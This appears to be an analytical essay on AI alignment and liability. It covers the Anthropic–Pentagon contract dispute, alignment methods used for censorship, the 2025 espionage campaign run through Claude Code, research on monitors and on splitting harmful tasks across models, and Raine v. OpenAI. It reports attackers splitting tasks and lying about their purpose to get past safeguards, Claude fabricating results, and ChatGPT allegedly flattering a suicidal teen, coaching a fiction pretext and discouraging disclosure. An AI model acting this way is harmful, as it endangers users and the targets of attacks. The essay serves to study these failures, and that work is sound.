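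Section 3252 uses "adversary" in the everyday sense of an enemy. The majority's reading of section 4713 is close to the security engineer's sense, in which an adversary need not intend harm. That sense is useful in system design, where treating an honest operator as an adversary doesn't harm the operator and may make the system more secure. It is more troubling as grounds for blacklisting a supplier. An engineer would first look for a way to limit what the supplier could do, such as keeping the old version available in case the new one causes problems.

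The statutes require the government to find that no "less intrusive measures" are reasonably available. Lin found no sign that Hegseth had considered any. The majority accepted that he could exclude Claude without examining every use of it by every major contractor, because that review would have been slow and uncertain.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought words such as "sabotage" showed that Congress was concerned with deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, shares this concern. The concern is serious because many suppliers limit what customers may do with their products, and under the majority's reading an official could treat ordinary limits as manipulation.

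The disagreement over free speech is mostly about the government's motive rather than the wording of the statutes. Lin pointed to the government's own explanations. Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown, and Hegseth's announcement condemned its "arrogance". She also noted that officials were talking with Anthropic about how to use its newer model, Mythos, after calling the company a threat. The appeals court thought Anthropic's refusal of the contract term was a sufficient explanation. The two explanations are hard to separate because Anthropic refused the term and criticised the government at the same time. But Lin was also reviewing the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, for which the government conceded there was no statutory basis, and these look much more like punishment than caution.

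On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because in three major cases since 2018 it has overturned panels that sided with the executive. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the ban across the rest of the government and the boycott by contractors.

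Neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or whether Claude is fit to control a weapon.

### How alignment affects other people

Suppose researchers had solved intent alignment, and Claude always tried to do what the Pentagon wanted and was capable enough to succeed. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons would then lose most of its force, but his objection to surveillance would become stronger.

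To see why, let q be the probability that a model does what its principal intends. Let B be the effect on everyone else when it does, and E the effect on them when it does something else. Both can be negative. Then

expected effect on others = qB + (1 − q)E

If better alignment raises q by a small amount Δ, the expected effect on others changes by Δ(B − E). Others gain if B is greater than E, meaning they are better off when the principal gets what it wants than when the model gets it wrong.

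With a weapon, that is often true. A missile that hits a tank is usually better for the neighbours than one that hits their flats. With surveillance of a government's critics, it is probably false. A model that loses track of half of them is a bad tool, and the critics are better off for it. (This isn't certain, because a bad model may also accuse people who have done nothing.)

The formula covers a single use, but people use reliable tools more often. A weapon that makes half as many mistakes per strike can still kill more bystanders if commanders order three times as many strikes. So better alignment can make each use safer for outsiders without making them safer overall.

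Obedient models also remove an accidental safeguard, which is that large organisations need many people, any of whom can refuse an order or expose it. Suppose a secret programme to monitor a government's opponents employs 1,000 analysts, each with a 0.5% chance per year of going to a journalist. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99%. If models do the reading and the programme needs only ten people, the chance falls to about 5%. These figures are invented, and real analysts' decisions aren't independent, since analysts hire, frighten and reassure each other. But it is hard to dispute that a programme needing fewer people is less likely to be refused or exposed.

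Alignment is still usually good, because most principals want things that are harmless or useful to other people, and a model that does what those principals want is better overall.

### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (2022), by the economist Anton Korinek and the policy researcher Avital Balwit, distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. Direct alignment concerns whether a system achieves its operator's goals, while social alignment concerns its effects on wider groups, including externalities, which are costs that fall on people who had no part in the decision. For example, a factory that makes exactly the steel its owner wants but poisons a river has a social alignment problem.

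Korinek and Balwit thought the two problems needed different solutions. Engineers can try to improve a system that fails its operator, but when a system serves its operator at other people's expense, people's goals conflict, and somebody has to settle the conflict through norms or law. Korinek and Balwit wanted society to enforce existing norms on developers and operators and to devise new ones for AI systems themselves.

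The Pentagon case is awkward for this solution because the government usually corrects a private company's externalities, but here the government was the operator. It argued that its own view of what was lawful should be enough. The solution can still work if another part of the state, such as Congress or a court, imposes the limits.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) argues that an aligned assistant must respond appropriately to the competing claims of users, developers and society, under principles that come from fair deliberation across society. By this definition, a model that perfectly served a harmful operator would be misaligned, which is probably closer to what most people hope the word means. But the definition would not have ended the dispute, because Hegseth could say that society had already deliberated and that the result was American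 law, and Amodei could say that the law was out of date.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024) that no technical work on safety or alignment is inherently good for humanity. He argued that whether an advance helps depends on what people and institutions do with it, so researchers need a "social model", an account of who will use their work and for what.

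Claude's history gives Critch some support. A model that ignored instructions would have been no use to the Pentagon. Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and a model's practical capability depends partly on training it to follow instructions reliably. Anthropic's alignment researchers presumably didn't do that work to help anyone surveil Americans, but it would have made Claude more useful for that purpose.

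Christiano never claimed otherwise. He deliberately left the choice of good goals to other work, which is a fair defence of his definition. Work on alignment in this narrow sense is also worth doing whatever one thinks of governments, because even a good principal can't do much good with a machine that pursues its own ends, and no law can make such a machine obey.

The reply is less convincing as a defence of putting most of the effort into the narrow problem. If work on one part of a problem advances much faster than work on the rest, outsiders may be worse off in the meantime. Critch's argument doesn't show that this is happening. It also applies to other kinds of research, since governance research can end up in the wrong hands too. But it does show that "this helps alignment" doesn't settle the discussion.

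### Alignment methods as tools of censorship

A model can also harm people by refusing. In 2026, Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann of LMU Munich published a position paper, *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They argue that the methods used to stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can stop it from discussing history and politics equally well. They say governments and the companies that train the models could misuse these methods on a large scale.

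Ball and Hackemann draw their evidence mainly from China, where rules introduced in 2023 require generated content to reflect "socialist core values". China's internet regulator reportedly makes companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are acceptable. Companies also need 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek therefore decline to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. Ball and Hackemann also cite Elon Musk, who publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his own company's model.

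They compare three points at which a censor can intervene:

- Filtering the training data is expensive, and only the developer can do it, but the model never learns what the censor removed.
- Training a finished model to refuse costs less. The change persists, though users can sometimes get around it.
- Hidden instructions and filters added while the model is running are cheap and easy to change, and have the shallowest effect.

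Filtering can also affect other countries' models. Some Western models give censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese, apparently because so much of the available text in that language has been censored.

Better alignment methods let a censor suppress an idea however a user phrases it, and give a smooth, slanted answer where a blocked page would have made the reader suspicious. Cruder censorship, such as a list of forbidden words, needs no alignment research, and governments censored newspapers and search engines long before anyone trained a language model.

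Research on resisting jailbreaks raises the same difficulty. In the developer's threat model, the adversary is a user who tries to get past the model's refusals. Making the model more robust against that user strengthens whoever decides what it refuses. This benefits everyone else when the refusals concern nerve agents, but it can also stop a student from using a jailbreak to learn the truth about Tiananmen Square.

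Ball and Hackemann would let alignment research continue, but they call for competition between models, audits that can verify what a model is aligned to, and public education. They also want researchers to think more about misuse, which they define as use that violates internationally recognised human rights or that serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision. By the second test, Anthropic's two prohibitions look fairly innocent, because the company stated them in a contract and argued about them with the Pentagon. It would be harder to defend a company that quietly trained the same preferences into a model.

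### Who may set the limits

People who want to protect outsiders from a harmful principal can rely on the law, a contract, or the model's refusal. The dispute tested all three to some extent.

Anthropic's prohibitions mostly did not rely on the model refusing requests. Lin found that the limits on the Pentagon's use were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Claude Gov's monitoring records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitoring can't block anything. If the Pentagon had broken the contract in secret, Anthropic might never have found out. Any Americans under surveillance would have been in an even worse position, since they weren't parties to the contract and had no reason to know it existed.

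The prohibition on mass surveillance also covered only Americans. This may be a reasonable compromise for a company selling to American intelligence agencies, but it shows that the supplier decides whom its terms protect.

Because of the contract, the Pentagon had to ask before it could openly use Claude for the two purposes, and the request led to months of public argument. The public would have learned less if Anthropic had agreed at once. But the Pentagon could respond by trying to ruin Anthropic, and few companies will insist on a clause at that risk.

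Law is usually the better constraint, because it binds every supplier and customer, and voters can change it. It is weakest when the principal is a government agency whose lawyers decide, often in secret, what counts as lawful. "All lawful uses" also permits uses that the law does not yet address.

A model's refusals would still work as a safeguard where a contract fails, because the model can refuse in a secret programme as easily as in a public one, and it doesn't need to be able to report anyone. If Claude Gov reliably declined to compile files on peaceful protesters, it could replace some of the reluctance lost with the 1,000 analysts. Refusal would still be an imperfect defence, because an operator with time and control of the machine can split a task into innocent-looking parts, as Li did to identify Anthropic's interviewees.

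The objection to such a model is that it moves power from the government to the developer. An analyst who refuses follows her own conscience, and her colleagues may disagree with her. But every copy of Claude has had the same training, so a few unelected people at a company with commercial interests would in effect be deciding for all the analysts at once.

This objection is right that the developer gains power, but it can overstate how much. A developer that can only make a model refuse has a veto, which is less dangerous than the ability to give orders because it can stop a surveillance programme but can't start one. China's chatbots show that a veto is still a great deal of power when it covers what a whole population can read, so the number of prohibitions matters. Two prohibitions that the customer knows about before signing give a developer far less control than general permission for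 the model to act on the developer's idea of what is good.

Hegseth said that he had many other suppliers to choose from, and OpenAI's deal the same day suggests he was right. That makes it difficult to claim that Anthropic had seized control of military policy, but it also means that Anthropic's refusal alone did little to protect Americans. If every capable developer had refused, Americans would have had real protection, but private companies would also have held the veto that the Pentagon complained about. Any limits strong enough to restrain a government raise the question of who gave developers the right to set them.

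The Pentagon's operational fears are easier to address. A supplier could disclose its refusals before the sale, let the customer test them, promise not to change them in a version already in use, and give up any role in approving exceptions during an operation. Anthropic already met some of these conditions, and the rest seem negotiable.

Congress is better placed than either Amodei or Hegseth to settle the question of authority. It could prohibit the mass surveillance that Anthropic feared and set conditions for autonomous weapons, or it could authorise both. If it restricted them, a model that refused prohibited uses would be enforcing a public rule, and the complaint about a private veto would mostly disappear. If it authorised them, Anthropic could still decline to sell, as Amodei proposed, and the Pentagon could buy from someone else.

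## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

The Pentagon told Anthropic openly how it wanted to use Claude, but some other customers hide their plans. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that attackers were breaking into organisations' networks with Claude Code, a programming tool that lets Claude write software and run commands on a computer. Anthropic disclosed the campaign on 13 November and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

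The operators misrepresented their purpose to Claude and split the work into tasks that each looked legitimate. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, from exploring the networks to sorting the stolen data. The operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as which data to take. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

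Claude also made things up. It sometimes reported stolen passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

The sustained activity set off Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days the company traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the data. Afterwards Anthropic improved its classifiers (filters trained to recognise harmful use) and began work on ways to detect automated attacks earlier.

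### What outsiders doubted

Nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had reasons to look vigilant and to make its model look powerful. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the company had published no indicators of compromise, the network addresses and other traces that let defenders check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, replied in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company had shared them privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up and which the attackers could have done with standard tools.

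Klein based the attribution to China on the choice of targets and on similarities to earlier Chinese operations. The hackers also kept office hours, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday, but this evidence is weak because anyone can imitate a work schedule. Klein said he had more evidence that he couldn't disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American company's model, where it was likely to get caught, and suspected that the hackers wanted attention. Or they may just have thought Claude was the best tool available.

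The 80% to 90% figure attracted the most doubt. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found it hard to believe because the phases of a complex attack are difficult to link without people checking the results. Klein himself said that people did the hardest part, which was building the software that directed Claude.

Most of the experts in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* thought the case was worrying whether Claude had done 50% of the work or 90%. That is reasonable, but the number does matter for scale. If a model does a share *a* of the work on each target, and the operators' time is the bottleneck, they can handle more targets by a factor of

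1 / (1 − a)

This is 2 if the model does 50% of the work, 5 at 80% and 10 at 90%. Klein's estimate that the campaign would otherwise have needed about ten people fits the top of the range. The formula leaves out the work of building the software, but the operators had to do that only once.

### What happened next

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, every class of attacker the company investigated had adopted the 2025 group's way of working, in some cases with frameworks that anyone can download. A French-speaking activist working alone targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and media, and broke into at least 14. The activist used access keys stolen from Anthropic's paying customers, which made the attacks look like those customers' own activity.

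Some operations ran for hours or days with little supervision, although people still chose the targets and decided what to do with the results. A person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins, so more autonomous attacks aren't necessarily more harmful. Anthropic found no cyberattacks that used its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. This time it published indicators of compromise for several of the groups, which partly answers Beaumont's criticism.

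Bans often had little effect. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the people behind a platform that gave biologists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it, but they were back within days. Their software also used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

### The purpose a model can see

Under Christiano's definition of alignment, the espionage campaign isn't a clear failure, even though Claude's work served the operators' real purpose as well as the one they gave it. If Anthropic was Claude's principal, Claude may have been aligned but mistaken, like the assistant who bought apples, because it was trying to do work that Anthropic allows but misunderstood what the work was. If the operators were its principals, Claude did what they wanted without knowing why.

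The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that this problem is unavoidable. Their example is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the model writing the email never sees. A model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, for example in the software that scans incoming mail.

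They allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should always refuse to make them. Developers may also reasonably accept a blanket refusal where it barely inconveniences honest users. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), is closer to their view than the two titles suggest. He argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful.

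The argument is weaker for agents than for a model that writes one email. Claude Code carried out the intrusions, so it had access to much more evidence than the model that wrote the phishing email in the example. A company may well hire someone to test whether an outsider can get into its database, but the tester has little reason to sort the contents by their value to a spy, as Claude did. A more suspicious model might have stopped at the sorting, although the attackers already had the data by then.

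Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that an operator can detect misuse more easily by looking back over an account than a model can by judging one request. Suppose one in 10,000 customers who ask for security work is an attacker, and each of his requests is only 10% more typical of attackers than of honest testers. If the requests are independent, the odds that he is an attacker after n requests are

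(1 / 9,999) × 1.1^n

After one request, the probability is still about 0.01%, but after 100 it is about 58%. A model that processes the requests one at a time can't make this calculation. An operator that keeps records can, unless the attacker spreads the requests over many accounts or companies.

### Splitting work between models

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) had already tested what happens when an attacker uses more than one model. In its threat model, the attacker chooses at each step which model to ask and what to ask it, and succeeds if he gets a harmful output that he couldn't have produced himself. He can give the difficult but harmless work to a powerful model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful work to a weaker model that doesn't.

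In one experiment, researchers asked models to write working programs with deliberate security holes, across 300 test cases. Claude 3 Opus refused, while the weaker Llama 2 70B usually couldn't write a program that worked. Neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone, even when the researchers split the task into steps, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. Another language model graded the results, which is less reliable than grading by security experts. Calling some of the weaker models "safe" also overstates their safety, since Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time by itself.

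Those models are now obsolete, but later research has mostly supported the general finding. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that splitting up a task helped attackers, though it helped less with cyberattack questions than with biology questions. The covert biology platform shows that people outside research settings also turn to a second model when the first refuses.

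Researchers have since tried to detect attacks that are split across conversations. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested detectors on 336 cases. A detector that judged each conversation separately caught 44.6% of the attacks. Another, which ignored users' stated aims and tracked what each user had obtained across all their conversations, caught 75%, and its flags were almost as reliable. However, it recognises only attacks that experts have described in advance, and it assumes that the attacker uses one account.

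An operator would also have to record what every user obtained. Because attackers are rare, most flags on a large service would probably be false alarms, as with software meant to detect violent users.

A monitor can correctly flag an attack but do so too late, because closing the attacker's account doesn't recover stolen data. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested whether monitors raised their first alarm between an agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. On tasks split into parts, the best monitors scored a harmful transcript higher than a harmless one about 95% of the time. But all the monitors were poor at identifying when the harm began.

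### What a vendor owes

The attackers are to blame for the espionage, but security practice also expects a vendor to anticipate known attacks, fix flaws, warn victims and accept reports from outsiders. By contrast, the later intrusion at Hugging Face had no human attacker, and *Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a developer's legal liability.

Anthropic could have anticipated this kind of attack. Jones and colleagues published their experiments, which used Anthropic's models, 15 months before the company detected the campaign. According to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, Anthropic's Logan Graham told Congress that the group had put significant resources into getting around the safeguards. The group's effort makes the failure more understandable, but a leading AI company should expect foreign intelligence services to be among its adversaries.

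A vendor may anticipate an attack without being able to prevent it. If Claude refused all security work, honest testers would lose a useful tool. For advanced biology, Anthropic has concluded that it can't reliably identify a user's intent and should offer the most powerful capabilities only to users it has checked. The same approach could work for security testing, especially if the operator also confirmed that the network's owner had agreed to the test. But independent researchers might find it harder to qualify, and anyone who stole a trusted customer's key would get that customer's access.

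The duty to fix flaws changes most. In ordinary software, the vendor corrects the faulty code and customers install the update. No single line of code can be corrected to stop Claude from doing legitimate-looking work for someone who is lying to it, and making the model more suspicious also makes it refuse more honest people. Some AI flaws are easier to fix. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that US government testers found a way to take over users' sessions with ChatGPT Agent, partly through conventional software flaws, and that OpenAI fixed it within one business day. But UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could still get around the safeguards of every system it tested. For flaws like these, a vendor can reasonably promise to keep making attacks harder, as banks do with card fraud, but not to eliminate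 them.

Warning victims is, if anything, easier for an AI company than for a firm that sells ordinary software, which often can't see who is attacking whom with it. Anthropic had records of the targets. Without logs, it would have had much less to tell them. A 2015 US law encourages companies to share information about threats by giving them some protection from liability. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) records that, at the same hearing, Representative Shri Thanedar urged Congress to extend the law for ten years before it expired the next month.

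Many AI vendors handle outside reports poorly. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* that 36% of 264 vendors gave researchers no way to report a flaw, and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-specific risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that most leading developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. Barton-Cooper once emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon and got only an automated reply.

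OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons, but they require researchers to sign confidentiality agreements, which may prevent them from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has no such agreement and lets researchers tell other vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house for all developers, modelled on one that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Google objects that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix, so disclosure programmes are the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google may be right about some jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave about others.

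Better reporting of jailbreaks would probably not have prevented the espionage campaign, because researchers had already published the general method. Reports of misuse might have helped more. For example, Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators, who could see what the operators were broadcasting.

### When the weights are public

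The developer can carry out most of these duties only if it runs the model itself. Once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can run a copy on their own computers. The developer can't see what those users ask, ban them or warn their victims. It can release a safer version, but attackers can keep using the old one or remove the safeguards with further training. Outside reports still help the developer improve its next model and tell defenders what to expect.

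The developer therefore has to do most of its work before release. It should test what a determined attacker could do with the model, both alone and combined with other models, after removing the safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor would compare the result with what attackers can already do using existing tools, which is a sensible way to avoid attributing old dangers to a new model. In 2024 they thought open models added little risk from automated discovery of software vulnerabilities. That judgement needs revisiting now that agents carry out whole attacks.

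Competitors can copy a model's abilities even when its weights are private. They have trained models on millions of Claude's answers, and Anthropic warns that its safeguards don't carry over to those models. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, US government evaluators judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights are public, to be about eight months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks. If that gap persists, safeguards on the best closed models give defenders about eight months to prepare before attackers can get similar abilities without those safeguards.

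Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts an open or closed model for others to monitor for misuse and report it. This would cover the cloud companies through which many people use open models, but not a spy agency that runs a model on its own machines or a patient who does the same to keep her medical questions private.

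## Raine v. OpenAI and the defence that the user circumvented safeguards

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August. OpenAI has accused Adam of misleading ChatGPT. The hackers who used Claude Code misled a model to hurt other people, whereas the person harmed in this case was the user himself. No jury has yet decided between the two sides' accounts.

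Adam's parents give their account in the *First Amended Complaint*. Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, and within months he was confiding in it about his anxiety and then about suicide. The Raines allege that it gave him information about methods, advised him not to open up to his mother, and offered to help him write a farewell letter. They acknowledge that it often suggested he seek help but say it continued the conversation anyway.

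OpenAI's software allegedly flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. ChatGPT's memory, which stores details about a user for later conversations, had recorded that he was 16. According to the parents, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It also argued that if the death had any "cause", it was at least partly Adam's own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the chatbot (quoted in Radio Royal).

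OpenAI relied heavily on its terms of use. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*, the terms require anyone under 18 to have a parent's consent and forbid all users to ask for help with self-harm. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* quotes another term, which forbids users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". OpenAI also cited a help page that tells users to verify ChatGPT's answers, which is good advice about factual errors but has little to do with this case.

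OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, he also told the chatbot he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life. The referrals count in OpenAI's favour, but they don't show that the other replies were safe, since ChatGPT could give a helpline number and a dangerous answer in the same conversation. Even if every referral answered a flagged message, ChatGPT referred him for help after only about one in four of the 377 flagged messages.

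According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI's lawyers say that Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. The Raines allege that the chatbot showed him how to do this in March 2025, when it offered to help with a question about suicide if he was asking for a piece of writing, and added that it was there for him if his reasons were personal. They say that when it resisted his next question, he said he was working on a character, and it answered. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Claims Journal (2025) and other outlets that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

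If the exchange happened as the Raines describe it, "circumvented" is a poor word for what the user did. A guard who tells a visitor which answer will open the door bears some responsibility for what follows. But one exchange isn't enough to show who led whom over thousands of messages. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats, and says it gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025 the family chose to keep only some of them sealed.

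Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that in early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated about a dozen suits over ChatGPT and mental health, including the Raines'. By 1 December 2026 there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

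### An adversary who needs protecting

A security engineer writing a threat model for this case would have to list Adam Raine as both the protected party and, by OpenAI's account, the adversary who defeated the safeguards.

Most security defences assume that the attacker and the victim are different people. An operator can close an attacker's account, slow him down, or hide from him how the filter works, without having to consider how this affects him. Closing a suicidal teenager's account might stop ChatGPT from giving him a dangerous answer, but might also end the only conversation in which he had told anyone the truth. Treating him with suspicion could teach him to hide his feelings better.

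Engineers have dealt with this problem in child-resistant medicine packaging, where the child is both the adversary and the person being protected. Under US rules, manufacturers test the packaging on children of about four. The children get five minutes to open it, then watch an adult open it and get five more minutes, with permission to use their teeth. At least 80% of them must fail, and nobody accuses a child who succeeds of circumventing a safety mitigation.

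A 16-year-old, unlike a toddler, can plan and can lie about why he is asking. An adult has an even stronger claim to decide what to read and to keep his reasons private. But the comparison with a toddler shows how OpenAI's argument differs from the engineer's use of the word "adversary". When security engineers name someone as an adversary, the designer becomes responsible for building something that withstands him, and his success is evidence against the design. OpenAI cites Adam's alleged success in getting around the safeguards as a reason to hold him responsible.

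The word "attack" also suggests more planning than a person in his position needed. Someone in distress may return to the same subject hundreds of times because they can't stop thinking about it. If ChatGPT responds safely to 99.5% of such messages, the calculation used earlier for an attacker's 200 attempts gives about an 85% chance of at least one unsafe reply over 377 messages. The real chance may well be higher, because its replies can get worse as a conversation goes on.

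### Flattery and long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages over a long time it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the company was working on the problem.

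The Raines also cite test results from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, a later model. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on a self-harm test of single prompts and 73.5% on one of longer dialogues. OpenAI also designed the second test to be harder, so length may not explain the whole difference. But a company that looked only at the first score would have been far too confident in the model.

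Alignment researchers can explain part of what went wrong. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. A model trained this way can learn to flatter its users, a tendency known as sycophancy. This is mostly a nuisance when a user wants an opinion on a poem, but it is dangerous when he says his life is meaningless and the model agrees. A long, affectionate conversation can make this worse, because the model has many earlier agreeable replies to imitate.

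The Raines quote an admission by OpenAI that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an update that it released about two weeks after Adam died, so the transcripts are much better evidence of how the earlier version behaved. The Decoder also reports that an OpenAI developer called the model "insufficiently aligned".

Whether the chatbot was misaligned by Christiano's definition depends on what its principal wanted. If Adam was the principal, he wanted incompatible things. He asked about ways to die, but according to the complaint he also wrote that he wanted someone to find out and try to stop him. The chatbot allegedly urged him to keep it between the two of them. The definition, "trying to do what H wants", doesn't specify what a system should do when H, the principal, has conflicting wishes, and following his latest request is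 a bad way to choose between them.

If OpenAI was the principal, whether the model was misaligned depends on what OpenAI instructed it to do. OpenAI told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm, and a model that did so anyway was misaligned. But the Raines allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a rule requiring flat refusal with instructions to give users space "to feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it allegedly took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care" instead. To the extent that the model kept talking because of these instructions, it did what OpenAI asked.

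The parents claim both that ChatGPT worked as OpenAI designed it and that its safeguards broke down. These claims are in tension, but the law lets the parents plead both, and each could be true of different replies. The two problems need different remedies, though. Better training would help with the breakdown of safeguards, but it would also make the model follow a bad instruction from OpenAI more faithfully.

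The May 2024 change also has an innocent explanation. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and is told "I can't answer that" may feel rejected and not try again. A chatbot can continue the conversation without giving information about suicide methods, and OpenAI's instructions may have been a clumsy attempt at this.

### Design choices outside the model's motives

Much of the complaint concerns decisions that OpenAI made before Adam first used ChatGPT. The company switched memory on by default and gave ChatGPT a warm, human manner. It allegedly brought GPT-4o's launch forward to the day before a Google announcement and compressed months of planned safety tests into a week. The Raines say that ChatGPT refused outright to reproduce copyrighted books, but that OpenAI told it only to take care with requests about suicide. Edelson told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about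 whether OpenAI rushed out a dangerous product "to try to win the AI race".

An account of the model's motives can explain why a model might flatter a user, but not why a company would release a flattering model or let a child use the same version as an adult. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over similar choices. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states object to the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings and accuse the company of using sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent.

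OpenAI added parental controls after the Raines sued. The parents want more, including age verification for every user, automatic termination of conversations about suicide or self-harm, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor, according to Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen's Suicide*.

Age checks would miss many of the people at risk. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the ages of the five people whose deaths were at issue in an early group of the suits: 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Age checks would also make ChatGPT less anonymous for adults. In Adam's case, a check might have added little if ChatGPT had already recorded his age.

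### How the law divides responsibility

US product law uses several doctrines to divide blame, and the Raines' case involves nearly all of them. The outlines below describe California law.

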